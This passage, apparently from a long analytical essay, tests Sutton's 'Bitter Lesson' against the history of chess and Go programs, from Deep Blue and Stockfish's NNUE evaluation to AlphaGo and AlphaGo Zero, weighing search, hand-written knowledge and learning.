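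In early 1997 the team also ran a single new chip, slowed by a hardware bug, against two of the best commercial programs on a PC. The chip examined about as many positions a second as the faster program, and it won all ten games. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger in play between machines, although he warned that it kept exploiting the same weaknesses in its opponents. The result suggests that Deep Blue had much more than search speed, but applying that much chess knowledge to every position took a great deal of computation. By Hsu's figures, a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the chip's work on one position. Even at its reduced speed, the chip did the equivalent of roughly 7 to 14 billion instructions a second, far more than a PC of the time could.

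The contributions of search and chess knowledge to Deep Blue are hard to separate, even in principle. In ordinary software, a richer evaluation function slows the search, so programmers must trade one against the other. On Deep Blue's chips, the evaluation took the same time however many of the built-in features the team used. Search also made the knowledge more valuable. A program whose evaluation counts only captured pieces can discover by looking ahead that a pin is useful, because a pin often wins a piece. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that such effects grew as the search got deeper. If search and knowledge each made the other more useful, part of the gain can't be credited to either one alone.

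### What the match says about the essay

The history of the team's machines is the best evidence for Sutton's reading. These are the figures that Campbell and colleagues give:

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Groups of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| ChipTest-m | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 0.7–2 million | 4 |
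| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

ChipTest won half its games at its first tournament. A year later it won the same event, running eight times faster but still with a single group of features, though it had also gained an early version of the rule for following forced moves. An older program, Chess 4.5, gives clearer evidence for the effect of speed. Hsu and colleagues report that it played more than 200 rating points better on a computer ten times faster than its usual one. Nobody had comparable success with knowledge alone. The programs built mainly on human understanding never came close to the level of a world champion, and Hsu's experts had sometimes made Deep Thought worse. The forecast of 150 million positions a second was also close to the 126 million that Deep Blue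 averaged when it won.

The forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, however. In the same paper, Hsu and colleagues thought it conceivable that eight of the new chips, properly optimised, could match an unprepared Kasparov, but the following year he beat a machine with 216 of them. Speed and knowledge also rise together in the last two rows of the table, and only those two machines played Kasparov on close to equal terms.

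Campbell and colleagues, who built Deep Blue, conclude that no single factor won the match, and that the large search capacity, the selective search and the complex evaluation function "were all critical". In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, Campbell said that the team had doubled the machine's speed but had also added a lot more knowledge, so that Kasparov could not use the same tricks again. Chess knowledge may have mattered in the sixth game. Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn to expose Kasparov's king, and its high values for king safety led it to continue the attack where commercial programs tended to win back a pawn and lose the initiative. Hsu thought that even the 1996 machine would have lost from that position.

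The Deep Blue team started out caring only about speed and came to value chess knowledge more as its machines got faster. That is some reason to trust its judgment, even though people who build a machine may overrate whatever they worked on last. The team's experience is hard to reconcile with Sutton's third observation, that built-in knowledge reaches a plateau and then holds progress back. Chess knowledge had not reached a plateau by 1997. Nor had it made Deep Blue less able to use computation, which Sutton says such knowledge tends to do, but the team avoided this only by designing its own chips.

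The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, calls Deep Blue a "hybrid approach" that combined deep knowledge of chess with massive search. This description is more accurate than Sutton's. It also counts against Sutton's fourth observation, that the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach, because Deep Blue combined the two approaches he treats as opposed. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced a program built in 1997 using AlphaZero's self-play method. He does not conclude that Sutton is wrong in the long run.

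The guess is plausible, because the specialised chips that generated AlphaZero's training games did not exist in 1997. A defender of Sutton can accept it and reply that grandmasters' knowledge was a substitute for computation that was not yet available. Nielsen objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so a researcher cannot tell from the essay when the substitute will stop being useful.

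## Hand-written knowledge in chess programs after 1997

For two decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the strongest chess programs judged positions by hand-written features, and they kept getting stronger. AlphaZero, which learned only from its own games, overtook them in 2017. Stockfish, the best of them, adopted a learned evaluation in 2020 and dropped its hand-written one in 2023. Sutton is therefore right that learning eventually won. But the programs' ratings show no sign of the plateau that his third observation predicts, and there is little evidence that built-in knowledge held computer chess back.

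### Two decades of improvement

Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaZero, write that chess programs "continued to progress steadily beyond human level" after 1997. They describe in detail Stockfish 8, an open-source program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Like Deep Blue, it scored a position by adding up weighted features, including mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. It also had many hand-written rules about where to search. Some of these rules, such as searching further after a check, required knowledge of chess, while others, such as searching further when only one move is any good, did not.

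People chose the features, but they no longer set all the weights by judgment. Silver and colleagues report "a combination of manual and automatic tuning". Stockfish's developers test proposed changes with fishtest, a system in which volunteers' computers play the changed program against the unchanged one, sometimes for more than 100,000 games. A defender of Sutton can fairly call this a use of computation, but the computation went into selecting and weighting hand-written features, which Sutton says make it harder to benefit from computation.

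Programmers also tried learned evaluation functions. NeuroChess (1995) used a neural network and won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. Meep (2009) had hand-written features but learned their weights by self-play from random starting values, and it won 13 of 15 games against international masters. DeepChess (2016) learned from human games and reached the level of a strong grandmaster, far below the best programs. Silver and colleagues explain that alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with programs that used faster, hand-written evaluation functions. In this period, hand-written knowledge helped programs use computation well.

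### AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero's builders gave it the rules of chess, an input laid out like the board, and rough figures for the length of a game and the number of legal moves. It had no piece values and no opening book. It overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training and, once fully trained, played two main matches against that program. The 2017 preprint reported the first match, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reported the second.

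| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |

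By the Elo formula, the first score corresponds to a lead of 100 points and the second to a lead of 52. AlphaZero could be beaten even under the first match's conditions. Silver and colleagues report that it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24 of 1,200 further games that began from 12 popular human openings.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the result of the 100-game match was not very meaningful. In comments printed by Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, he made four complaints:

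- A fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, though its developers had worked hard on teaching it when to think longer.
- The version was a year old.
- It ran on far more threads than anyone had tested properly.
- Its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already searched, was much too small at one gigabyte.

He expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading, given the hardware behind those hours.

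The second match addressed most of these objections. Stockfish could manage its own time and had the same number of cores as in the TCEC. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, though longer thinking time may account for some of the rise. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won both matches by a large margin. Matthew Lai wrote in the forum thread *Alphazero news* that the result against the development version was very similar to the main one. The hash table may have mattered less than Romstad thought. In another thread, *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a user posted a 1,000-game test, played at less than two seconds a move, in which cutting the table to 1/128 of its size weakened Stockfish by about 11 points.

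AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, which Stockfish could not have used, so nobody could test the two programs on equal hardware. But AlphaZero also won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions, which a modest hardware advantage can't explain. Far more hardware went into training AlphaZero than into playing the matches.

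### Stockfish after its defeat

After losing to AlphaZero in 2017, Stockfish improved by more than the margin of its defeat while still using a hand-written evaluation, which suggests that hand-written evaluation had not reached its limit. The Stockfish team announced version 11 in January 2020 and put it 50 points above the previous version and 150 above the one that had lost to AlphaZero. An independent rating list published that month, Schüle (2020) in *CEGT*, shows a similar gain of 43 points over version 10.

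These gains show that a program built around hand-written evaluation was still improving quickly. They don't prove that Stockfish 11 would have beaten AlphaZero, because a program may gain more against its own earlier versions than against a very different opponent, and DeepMind never released AlphaZero for a rematch. The figures also combine gains from evaluation and search, so the evaluation alone could have plateaued.

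Leela Chess Zero offers a better comparison. It is an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, and volunteers train it on their own computers. Romstad had suggested in 2017 that such a project might work. Leela met Stockfish repeatedly in the TCEC final, a match of 100 games. According to the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish won in February 2019 by 10 wins to 9, with 81 draws, and in July 2020 by 23 to 16, with 61 draws. Leela took the title in two of the seasons between. Schüle's list from January 2020 rates Leela at 3484 on a graphics card and Stockfish 11 at 3458 on a single processor core.

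For about 18 months, the best self-taught program available to the public and the best program with hand-written evaluation were nearly equal in strength. When Sutton published his essay in March 2019, the reigning TCEC champion still used hand-written evaluation.

### A neural network inside alpha-beta search

Stockfish changed because programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, had found a way to make a neural network fast enough for alpha-beta search. Their design is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the letters are in reverse order). It relies on each move changing very little on the board.

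In the standard shogi version, which Stockfish's developers adapted, each input combines the square of a player's own king with the type, colour and square of one other piece. In chess that makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 possible inputs for each player, of which at most 30 are on at once. Each input has a list of 256 weights, and the first layer of the network adds up the lists for the inputs that are on. When a white knight moves from g1 to f3, the program doesn't repeat the whole sum. It corrects the old one:

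$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{knight on g1}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{knight on f3}}$$

With 30 pieces on the board besides the kings, a fresh sum would take 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions for each player, while the correction takes 512. A king move changes all of that player's inputs and requires a fresh sum, but most moves are not king moves. The later layers have only 32 units each. The whole computation runs on an ordinary processor.

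Stockfish's developers added NNUE on 6 August 2020 and kept the rest of the program, including its alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports gains of 93 and 89 points over the hand-written evaluation in tests of 60,000 and 40,000 games. The network's better evaluation more than made up for the slower search it caused. A copy of the project's wiki in the forum thread *SF wiki exploration* estimates that Stockfish typically examined about half as many positions per second with the network.

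Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation for three years after the merger. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) records that, on the day of the merger, a developer proposed using the network only when material was fairly even, because the old evaluation was faster.

### What the networks learned from

The first networks learned from the evaluation they were about to replace. In instructions from May 2020, which Desevac (2020), in *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)*, reposted, the developer known as nodchip described the procedure:

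1. Stockfish generates 10 million positions and scores each with the original, hand-written evaluation, looking eight plies ahead.
2. A network with random weights learns from these scores.
3. The improved program generates new positions and scores, and the network trains on those. The last two steps can repeat many times.

The later guide by nodchip, in *Stockfish NNUE*, likewise starts with data from the "classic eval". Stockfish's announcement says that the network trained on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate depth, but not which evaluation function produced them. It credits the first default network to the contributor sergiovieri. That network may have gone through several rounds of training, but the first round in nodchip's procedure uses the hand-written evaluation.

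A network trained this way can become more accurate than the hand-written evaluation because it learns from scores produced by searching with that evaluation. If the evaluation doesn't account for a trapped bishop, an eight-ply search may show that the bishop is lost, which lowers the score. The network then learns to recognise such positions without searching. Learning and search, the two methods Sutton recommends, started from human knowledge here and improved on it.

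Later networks relied less on that source. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) announced that Stockfish's newest network had been trained on Leela's data. The Stockfish team reported that version 14's network was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. For version 19, released in 2026, the team used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Leela learned from the rules and self-play, so the scores that Stockfish learns from no longer depend on hand-written chess knowledge. This change is the best support that the history of chess programs offers for Sutton's claim that learned knowledge eventually displaces hand-written knowledge.

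By 2023 Stockfish used its old evaluation only for positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided, where its speed outweighed its mistakes. In the note on its removal that July, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers called it "probably the best of its class" but said it had become unimportant. It made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and in three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the program's rating by about two points. According to the wiki, it was about 250 points weaker than the network. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it.

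### The strongest programs in 2026

Stockfish still leads. It won its 12th TCEC title in a row in the season that ended in April 2026, beating the newcomer Reckless 59–41 in the final. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that Stockfish scored 35 points in the qualifying league, Reckless 34, and third-placed Leela, the closest public relative of AlphaZero, 31.

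Stockfish combines a learned evaluation with a search that people have refined by hand for years, going far beyond plain alpha-beta. For instance, the Stockfish team says version 18 improved "Correction History", which adjusts the network's scores using patterns found during the search. People design such rules and keep the ones that pass testing on fishtest.

Hand-designed features have also returned to the network's input. The first networks received little more than the positions of the pieces. In November 2025 the developers added "threat inputs", which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes as pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square. A white knight on f3 and a black pawn on e5 would activate one. In April 2026 a developer added inputs for a pawn directly in front of another. In the 123,756-game test reported in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds »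 20260402-1832* (2026), the new version won 31,996 games and lost 31,497, a gain of 1.4 points by the Elo formula. Version 19 removed some redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns.

Developers choose these inputs, and training determines how much each one counts. Hsu proposed much the same division of labour in 1991. A defender of Sutton can point out that threats follow from the rules and involve no judgement about good play. They may also be a temporary aid for a small network that has to score millions of positions a second, since a larger one could work out the threats itself. Both replies are reasonable. Still, the developers of the strongest chess program have been adding human ideas to its learned evaluation five years after adopting it, which we would not expect from Sutton's argument.

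### Whether knowledge held chess back

Sutton claims that building in knowledge leaves a program less able to use more computation. The best evidence that this happened in chess comes from the 2017 AlphaZero preprint. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero and Stockfish increasing amounts of thinking time, and AlphaZero's rating rose faster. But AlphaZero also used a different kind of search, which averages the scores of many positions, so it is unclear from this experiment whether Stockfish's evaluation or its search was responsible for the difference.

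Shogi programmers were using learning on a large scale while chess programmers still relied on hand-written evaluation. Bonanza, which won the 2013 world computer shogi championship, used an evaluation tuned on expert games, and NNUE came from shogi. According to the forum post that Desevac copied, somebody had ported NNUE to Stockfish about a year earlier as a proof of concept. Chess programmers might therefore have switched somewhat sooner if their hand-written evaluation had been worse. If so, hand-written knowledge did delay progress, but probably by a few years at most.

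There is little sign that Stockfish's developers were too attached to their old methods to change. Nodchip's training instructions circulated at the end of May 2020, and the developers adopted the network about ten weeks later, after it had won its tests. The hand-written evaluation also made the change easier, because it let people train a first network on ordinary computers, without the 5,000 chips AlphaZero used.

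AlphaZero played its first match 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, and Stockfish adopted a neural network three years after that. Sutton gives no date for the "long run", so the delay doesn't refute him. But his advice concerns computation that arrives soon after a typical project ends. Chess programmers had far more computation within a few years of 1997, and for most of the next two decades their best use for it was to tune a hand-written evaluation function and search with it.

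## Human games and human features in Go programs

Sutton says that Go researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge and the game's special features, and that all of it "proved irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale. This is mostly true of the hand-written rules that Go programs relied on before 2006, but not of records of human games. For about ten years after search began to work in Go, the best programs used these records to decide which moves to search, and AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games before it beat a professional. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and played better still. Go programs eventually stopped needing human examples, but there is little evidence that the examples had been doing harm.

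### Go programs before 2006

Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 board. A player captures a group of stones by filling its last liberty (an empty point next to the group). Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, attributed the weakness of Go programs to the lack of a good evaluation function more than to the size of the board. Go on a small 9 × 9 board has a smaller game tree than chess, about $10^{85}$ positions against $10^{123}$, yet programs still played it badly. A chess programmer can start by counting pieces. The obvious equivalent in Go is to add one for every point that Black occupies or surrounds and subtract one for every point that White does. But this gives the right score only after the players have filled in nearly the whole board, which takes about 720 moves. Human players stop after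 about 250, because they can see which stones can't be saved. A program can't search 720 moves ahead, and to stop sooner it needs some of the knowledge people use to recognise those stones.

Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that Go programmers had to concentrate on evaluating positions and proposing moves, and use search only for verification. This supports Sutton's statement that researchers at first tried to avoid search. They did so because nobody had an evaluation function good enough for a search of the whole board, a reason Sutton leaves out.

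GNU Go, a free program, is an example of what they built instead. According to its documentation, it first finds each set of directly connected stones and looks for ways to capture or save it, giving up once the stones have five liberties. It then works out which sets the players can join or cut apart, which of the resulting groups will survive, and how much territory each side has. Next it compares the position with databases of patterns in all eight orientations, and each match suggests a move. It chooses among these moves mainly by the territory they would gain. According to the documentation's chapter on patterns, people wrote the main pattern files by hand.

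GNU Go never looked ahead over the whole board, but it ran many small searches to settle local questions. Other programs also searched locally. Gotools, for example, combined alpha-beta search with hand-written patterns to solve life-and-death problems (whether a surrounded group can survive) at the level of a very strong amateur, provided the area was enclosed and had at most 13 empty points. Researchers also exploited the special features that Sutton mentions. Late in a game, the board splits into separate local contests, and combinatorial game theory, a branch of mathematics, can treat the whole as their sum. Bouzy and Cazenave report that in some of these endgames, a program found play one point better than the professionals'.

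None of this produced a strong player. *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) described a program that used alpha-beta search, expert-system rules and patterns. It had won the US computer championship three times and ranked 13 kyu, the level of a weak club player. Zhixing Chen's Handtalk won every major computer championship from 1995 to 1997, and the ICGA Journal called his knowledge engineering "outstanding in the computer-Go world". Yet in 1998 the professional Janice Kim beat Handtalk after giving it a head start of more than 20 stones. Martin Müller, a computer-Go researcher, beat Many Faces of Go after giving it 29.

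Sutton's account fits this period well. Bouzy and Cazenave had even seen an early sign of later developments, as a very simple program that used random games and hardly any Go knowledge was beating much more complex programs on the 9 × 9 board.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo methods make up for the missing evaluation function by playing the game to its end. To score a position, the program plays many games from it, choosing random moves for both sides. Each of these games is called a playout, and the program needs only the rules to determine who won. The position's score is the share of playouts that end in a win.

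A reliable score takes a lot of playouts. Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, notes that the error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so an accuracy of one percentage point requires about 10,000 playouts for each move. Spending that many on a hopeless move is a waste. The program can instead give the next playout to the move with the highest value of

$$\text{UCB}_i = \frac{W_i}{N_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}} .$$

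Here $N_i$ is the number of playouts that have started with move $i$, $W_i$ is how many of them the program has won, $t$ is the total number of playouts, and $c$ is a constant that the programmer chooses. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose three moves have won 4 of 9 playouts, 2 of 6, and 14 of 15. With $c = 1$ their values are 1.06, 1.09 and 1.41, so the third move gets the next playout. With $c = 2$ the values are 1.67, 1.84 and 1.89, so the program will soon go back to the second move.

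Monte Carlo tree search applies this rule to the replies as well, and to the replies to those. It builds up a tree of positions in rounds:

1. From the current position, the program follows the highest-valued move for each side in turn until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. It plays the game out from there.
4. It records the result at every position it passed through.

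After many thousands of rounds, the program typically plays the move it has tried most often. Early in the search, a move's score averages the results of good and bad replies. Later, most playouts follow the opponent's best reply, so the average moves towards the value a minimax search would give.

The French researcher Rémi Coulom introduced the method in 2006 with his program Crazy Stone, which won an online tournament on the 9 × 9 board. The method is a good example of what Sutton recommends, because it needs little knowledge of Go and more playouts make it stronger. It is also selective, like the Type B chess programs, but it never discards a move permanently. If a move does badly at first, the program returns to it later, because the second term of the formula for that move grows while the program tries others.

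### Patterns from expert games

Purely random playouts misjudge many positions. If a group is safe only if its owner answers a particular threat, a random player will usually fail to do so, and the program will wrongly count the group as lost. Programmers therefore put Go knowledge into the playouts, some by writing patterns by hand. In 2007 Coulom published a way to learn the value of patterns from expert games, by treating the expert's move as the winner of a contest against the other legal moves.

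This became the standard approach. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, states that the strongest programs of the time all used Monte Carlo tree search with policies trained to predict expert moves. A policy is a rule or network that gives each legal move a probability. These policies narrowed the search to likely moves and chose the moves in the playouts.

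Programs that used the new search were much stronger than the older ones. In a tournament that DeepMind ran at five seconds a move, GNU Go had an Elo rating of 431 and Crazy Stone had 1929. The Elo formula gives GNU Go about a 1 in 5,600 chance of winning a game between them. Crazy Stone had 32 processors and GNU Go had one, but much of such a large gap must come from the new search.

It is harder to determine how much the expert games added. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with its neural networks switched off, which left a Monte Carlo program with fairly simple patterns. This version was rated 1457 on 48 processors, 472 points below Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo's playouts contained less handcrafted knowledge than those of the best programs, which may explain part of the difference. The two programs differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

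Programs that learned from self-play were much weaker in this period. NeuroGo used a neural network with a lot of Go knowledge built into its structure, while RLGO learned values for every possible 3 × 3 pattern of stones. Both reached a weak amateur level, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). Sutton knew this work first-hand because he co-authored a paper on RLGO.

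Human knowledge thus still mattered when search first worked in Go. Hand-written programs like GNU Go fell far behind, but programmers began using expert games to guide the search. A defender of Sutton can reply that the search of 2006 was not yet "at scale" and that AlphaGo was the real test.

### What AlphaGo learned from people

AlphaGo's search used three components that had learned from games, and a fourth helped to train one of them:

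| Component | What it learned from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Playout policy | 8 million positions from human games | Chose moves in the playouts |
| Policy network | About 30 million positions from human games | Suggested which moves to search |
| Self-play policy network | Games against earlier versions of itself, starting from the policy network's weights | Produced games for training the value network |
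| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | Estimated who would win |

DeepMind trained the policy network on positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs (6 to 9 dan) on KGS, an online Go server. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), and DeepMind held back a million positions for testing. The network then predicted the human player's move in 57.0% of the test positions. The best result any other research group had reported was 44.4%.

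The network's input consisted of 48 feature planes, each a 19 × 19 grid of numbers. Twelve held only the stones, the recent moves and a constant. Most of the rest encoded consequences of the rules, such as how many liberties a group had or how many stones a move would capture. Two dealt with ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board with an unbroken series of capture threats. With only the board and the move history, the best accuracy was 55.7%, so the extra features seem to have hardly mattered.

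This small gap overstates how much the features added to accuracy, because the 57.0% came from a larger network. Silver and colleagues report that in networks of equal size, the features raised accuracy only from 54.7% to 55.4%. But small differences in accuracy had a large effect on play. When AlphaGo searched with the network that lacked the features, it won only 34% of its games against AlphaGo with the full set, a loss of about 115 rating points. A defender of Sutton can fairly object that counting liberties takes no expertise beyond the rules, but ladders are closer to what a teacher would explain to a beginner.

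Human games were not enough to train AlphaGo's value network. DeepMind first trained it to predict the winner from positions in the KGS games, but it memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so 160,000 games provide only 160,000 results to learn from. DeepMind then used one position from each of 30 million self-play games, and the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. This is the strongest support in AlphaGo for Sutton's remark that learning a value function by self-play was also important. The self-play games still depended partly on human data, because the policy network trained on human games chose their opening moves.

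### How the parts worked together

AlphaGo replaced the second term of the earlier formula with a bonus that depends on the policy network:

$$u(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

$P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gives to move $a$ in position $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 40% that has been tried 79 times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of 0.5%. AlphaGo therefore spent most of its search on moves that strong human players might have made. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one playout.

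DeepMind tested how well AlphaGo played without some of these parts, using the same machine and five seconds a move each time:

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |

Removing search lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating the most, by 1,373 points, which supports Sutton. But removing the policy network, which had learned only from human games, lowered the rating by 813 points, even though a simpler pattern-based policy took the network's place. By comparison, moving the complete program from one machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs to a network of machines with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs raised the rating by 250 points.

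The version of AlphaGo without the value network had learned only from human games, and it still beat Crazy Stone in 98% of their games. Search guided by human examples would have produced the world's best Go program in 2015 without any self-play, although AlphaGo might not have beaten professionals without its value network.

Without search, AlphaGo's self-play policy network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one. But AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play training had concentrated on the single best move. A search needs several good candidates to compare. The self-play network was more useful for training the value network, so AlphaGo's final design used the human-trained network to propose moves and a value network trained on self-play games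 to judge positions.

In October 2015 this program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster informal ones. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues say it made up for this by choosing positions more intelligently and judging them more precisely, and call the approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". "Massive search" therefore describes AlphaGo less accurately than Deep Blue, but "massive computation" still fits, because running the networks on a position took several orders of magnitude more computation than a traditional evaluation.

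AlphaGo also differed from Deep Blue in having almost no hand-set weights. Its networks learned their weights by general-purpose methods, which Sutton would count in his favour. He might also count the human games as training data rather than human knowledge, just as he groups the huge training sets of speech recognition with computation. AlphaGo would then fit his argument well. But a defender who classifies the games this way cannot also treat AlphaGo Zero's success without them as evidence that programs do better without human knowledge, because AlphaGo would already have used very little of it.

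### AlphaGo without human games

A larger version of AlphaGo, which DeepMind calls AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Lee had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, started with random weights and learned only from games against itself, by the method that AlphaZero later used for chess. It used no extra input features and no playouts, and one network produced both the move probabilities and the value.

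To compare self-play with human examples, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves from the KGS games. The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. After three days, the self-taught network was much stronger but still worse at predicting professionals' moves (49.0% against 54.3%), so it had evidently found a different way to play.

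This shows that self-play is better than imitation alone. The network trained on human games was not trained further by self-play, so the result does not show that human games are a bad place to start.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The two programs had different network designs, so the score does not prove that human knowledge had held AlphaGo back, though people often cite it as proof. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games to measure the effect of each design. Switching to a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. Neither change removed any knowledge of Go, and residual networks came from image recognition. The match would probably have been very one-sided even if both programs had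 learned from human games.

AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same learning algorithm, search algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it began by learning from human games and used AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and playouts. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 after 40 days of training with a larger network.

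DeepMind's ratings from a separate tournament agree with that score. AlphaGo Zero had 5,185 points and Master had 4,858, a lead of 327. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero's expected score was

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-327/400}} \approx 0.87 .$$

AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739, which was 1,446 points below AlphaGo Zero. Master gained 1,119 of those points, or 77%, while still using human games, features and playouts. Dropping all three accounts for at most the remaining 327 points. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not give Master's training time, and if Master trained for less than AlphaGo Zero's 40 days, some of the 327 points reflect that difference. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the human games from that of the features or the playouts.

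Sutton's "or worse" depends largely on this gap. Master lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero, so it was clearly weaker. But Master was already far better than any human player, so learning from people had not limited it to what people knew. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, expert data "may impose a ceiling" on a system that learns from it, but nobody trained Master long enough to find out where its ceiling was, if it had one.

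Sutton's word "irrelevant" is easier to defend. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner openings and later preferred some that professionals had not known. When Sutton wrote his essay in March 2019, anyone with enough computing power could build a superhuman Go program without using human games. AlphaGo Zero was published 19 months after AlphaGo Lee's victory, while chess programs took much longer to give up hand-written evaluation.

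### The hardware for playing and for training

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48. These figures can give the impression that DeepMind had achieved more with less computation. The power consumption chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), published with the announcement, strengthens this impression because it lists only the hardware each version used to play. Silver and Hassabis attribute the improvement mainly to the algorithm.

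Training took far more than four TPUs. DeepMind used 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers just to adjust the network's weights. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not report how many machines generated the self-play games, but its other figures allow an estimate. In the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 150 moves, the typical length given in the AlphaGo paper, this adds up to more than nine years of play. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have had more than 1,000 games running at once.

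AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton's argument because it replaced human examples with an enormous amount of computation, most of it done before the matches. It also needed search when it played. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the complete program and slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

### The structure that AlphaGo Zero kept

The title of the AlphaGo Zero paper promises mastery "without human knowledge", but Silver and colleagues list what the program had from the start:

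- It knew the rules, including which moves were legal and how to score a finished game.
- Its input was a 19 × 19 image, to match the grid of the board.
- It used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing, both by adding turned and mirrored positions to its training data and by turning positions at random during search.
- It saw every position from the point of view of the player to move, since the rules treat the two colours alike except for the points that compensate White for moving second.

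AlphaGo Zero also had convolution, which fits Go well. Most of this is built-in structure as the introduction defines it, and none of it is strategy. AlphaGo Zero even lacked a rule that every earlier program had used, which was not to fill in one's own eyes (the enclosed spaces that keep a group alive).

Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, and Go offers some support for this. Earlier programmers had forced the filters in their networks to respond identically to a pattern and to its rotations and reflections. According to the AlphaGo paper, this can help a small network but makes a larger one worse, because it stops the filters from recognising particular asymmetric patterns. The assumption that Go has these symmetries was correct, but building it in too rigidly still did harm once networks grew. This matches Sutton's second and third observations better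 than anything else in the history of Go programs. DeepMind kept the knowledge but moved it from the filters to the way the program used its data, and AlphaZero later did not use it.

### KataGo and the return of Go features

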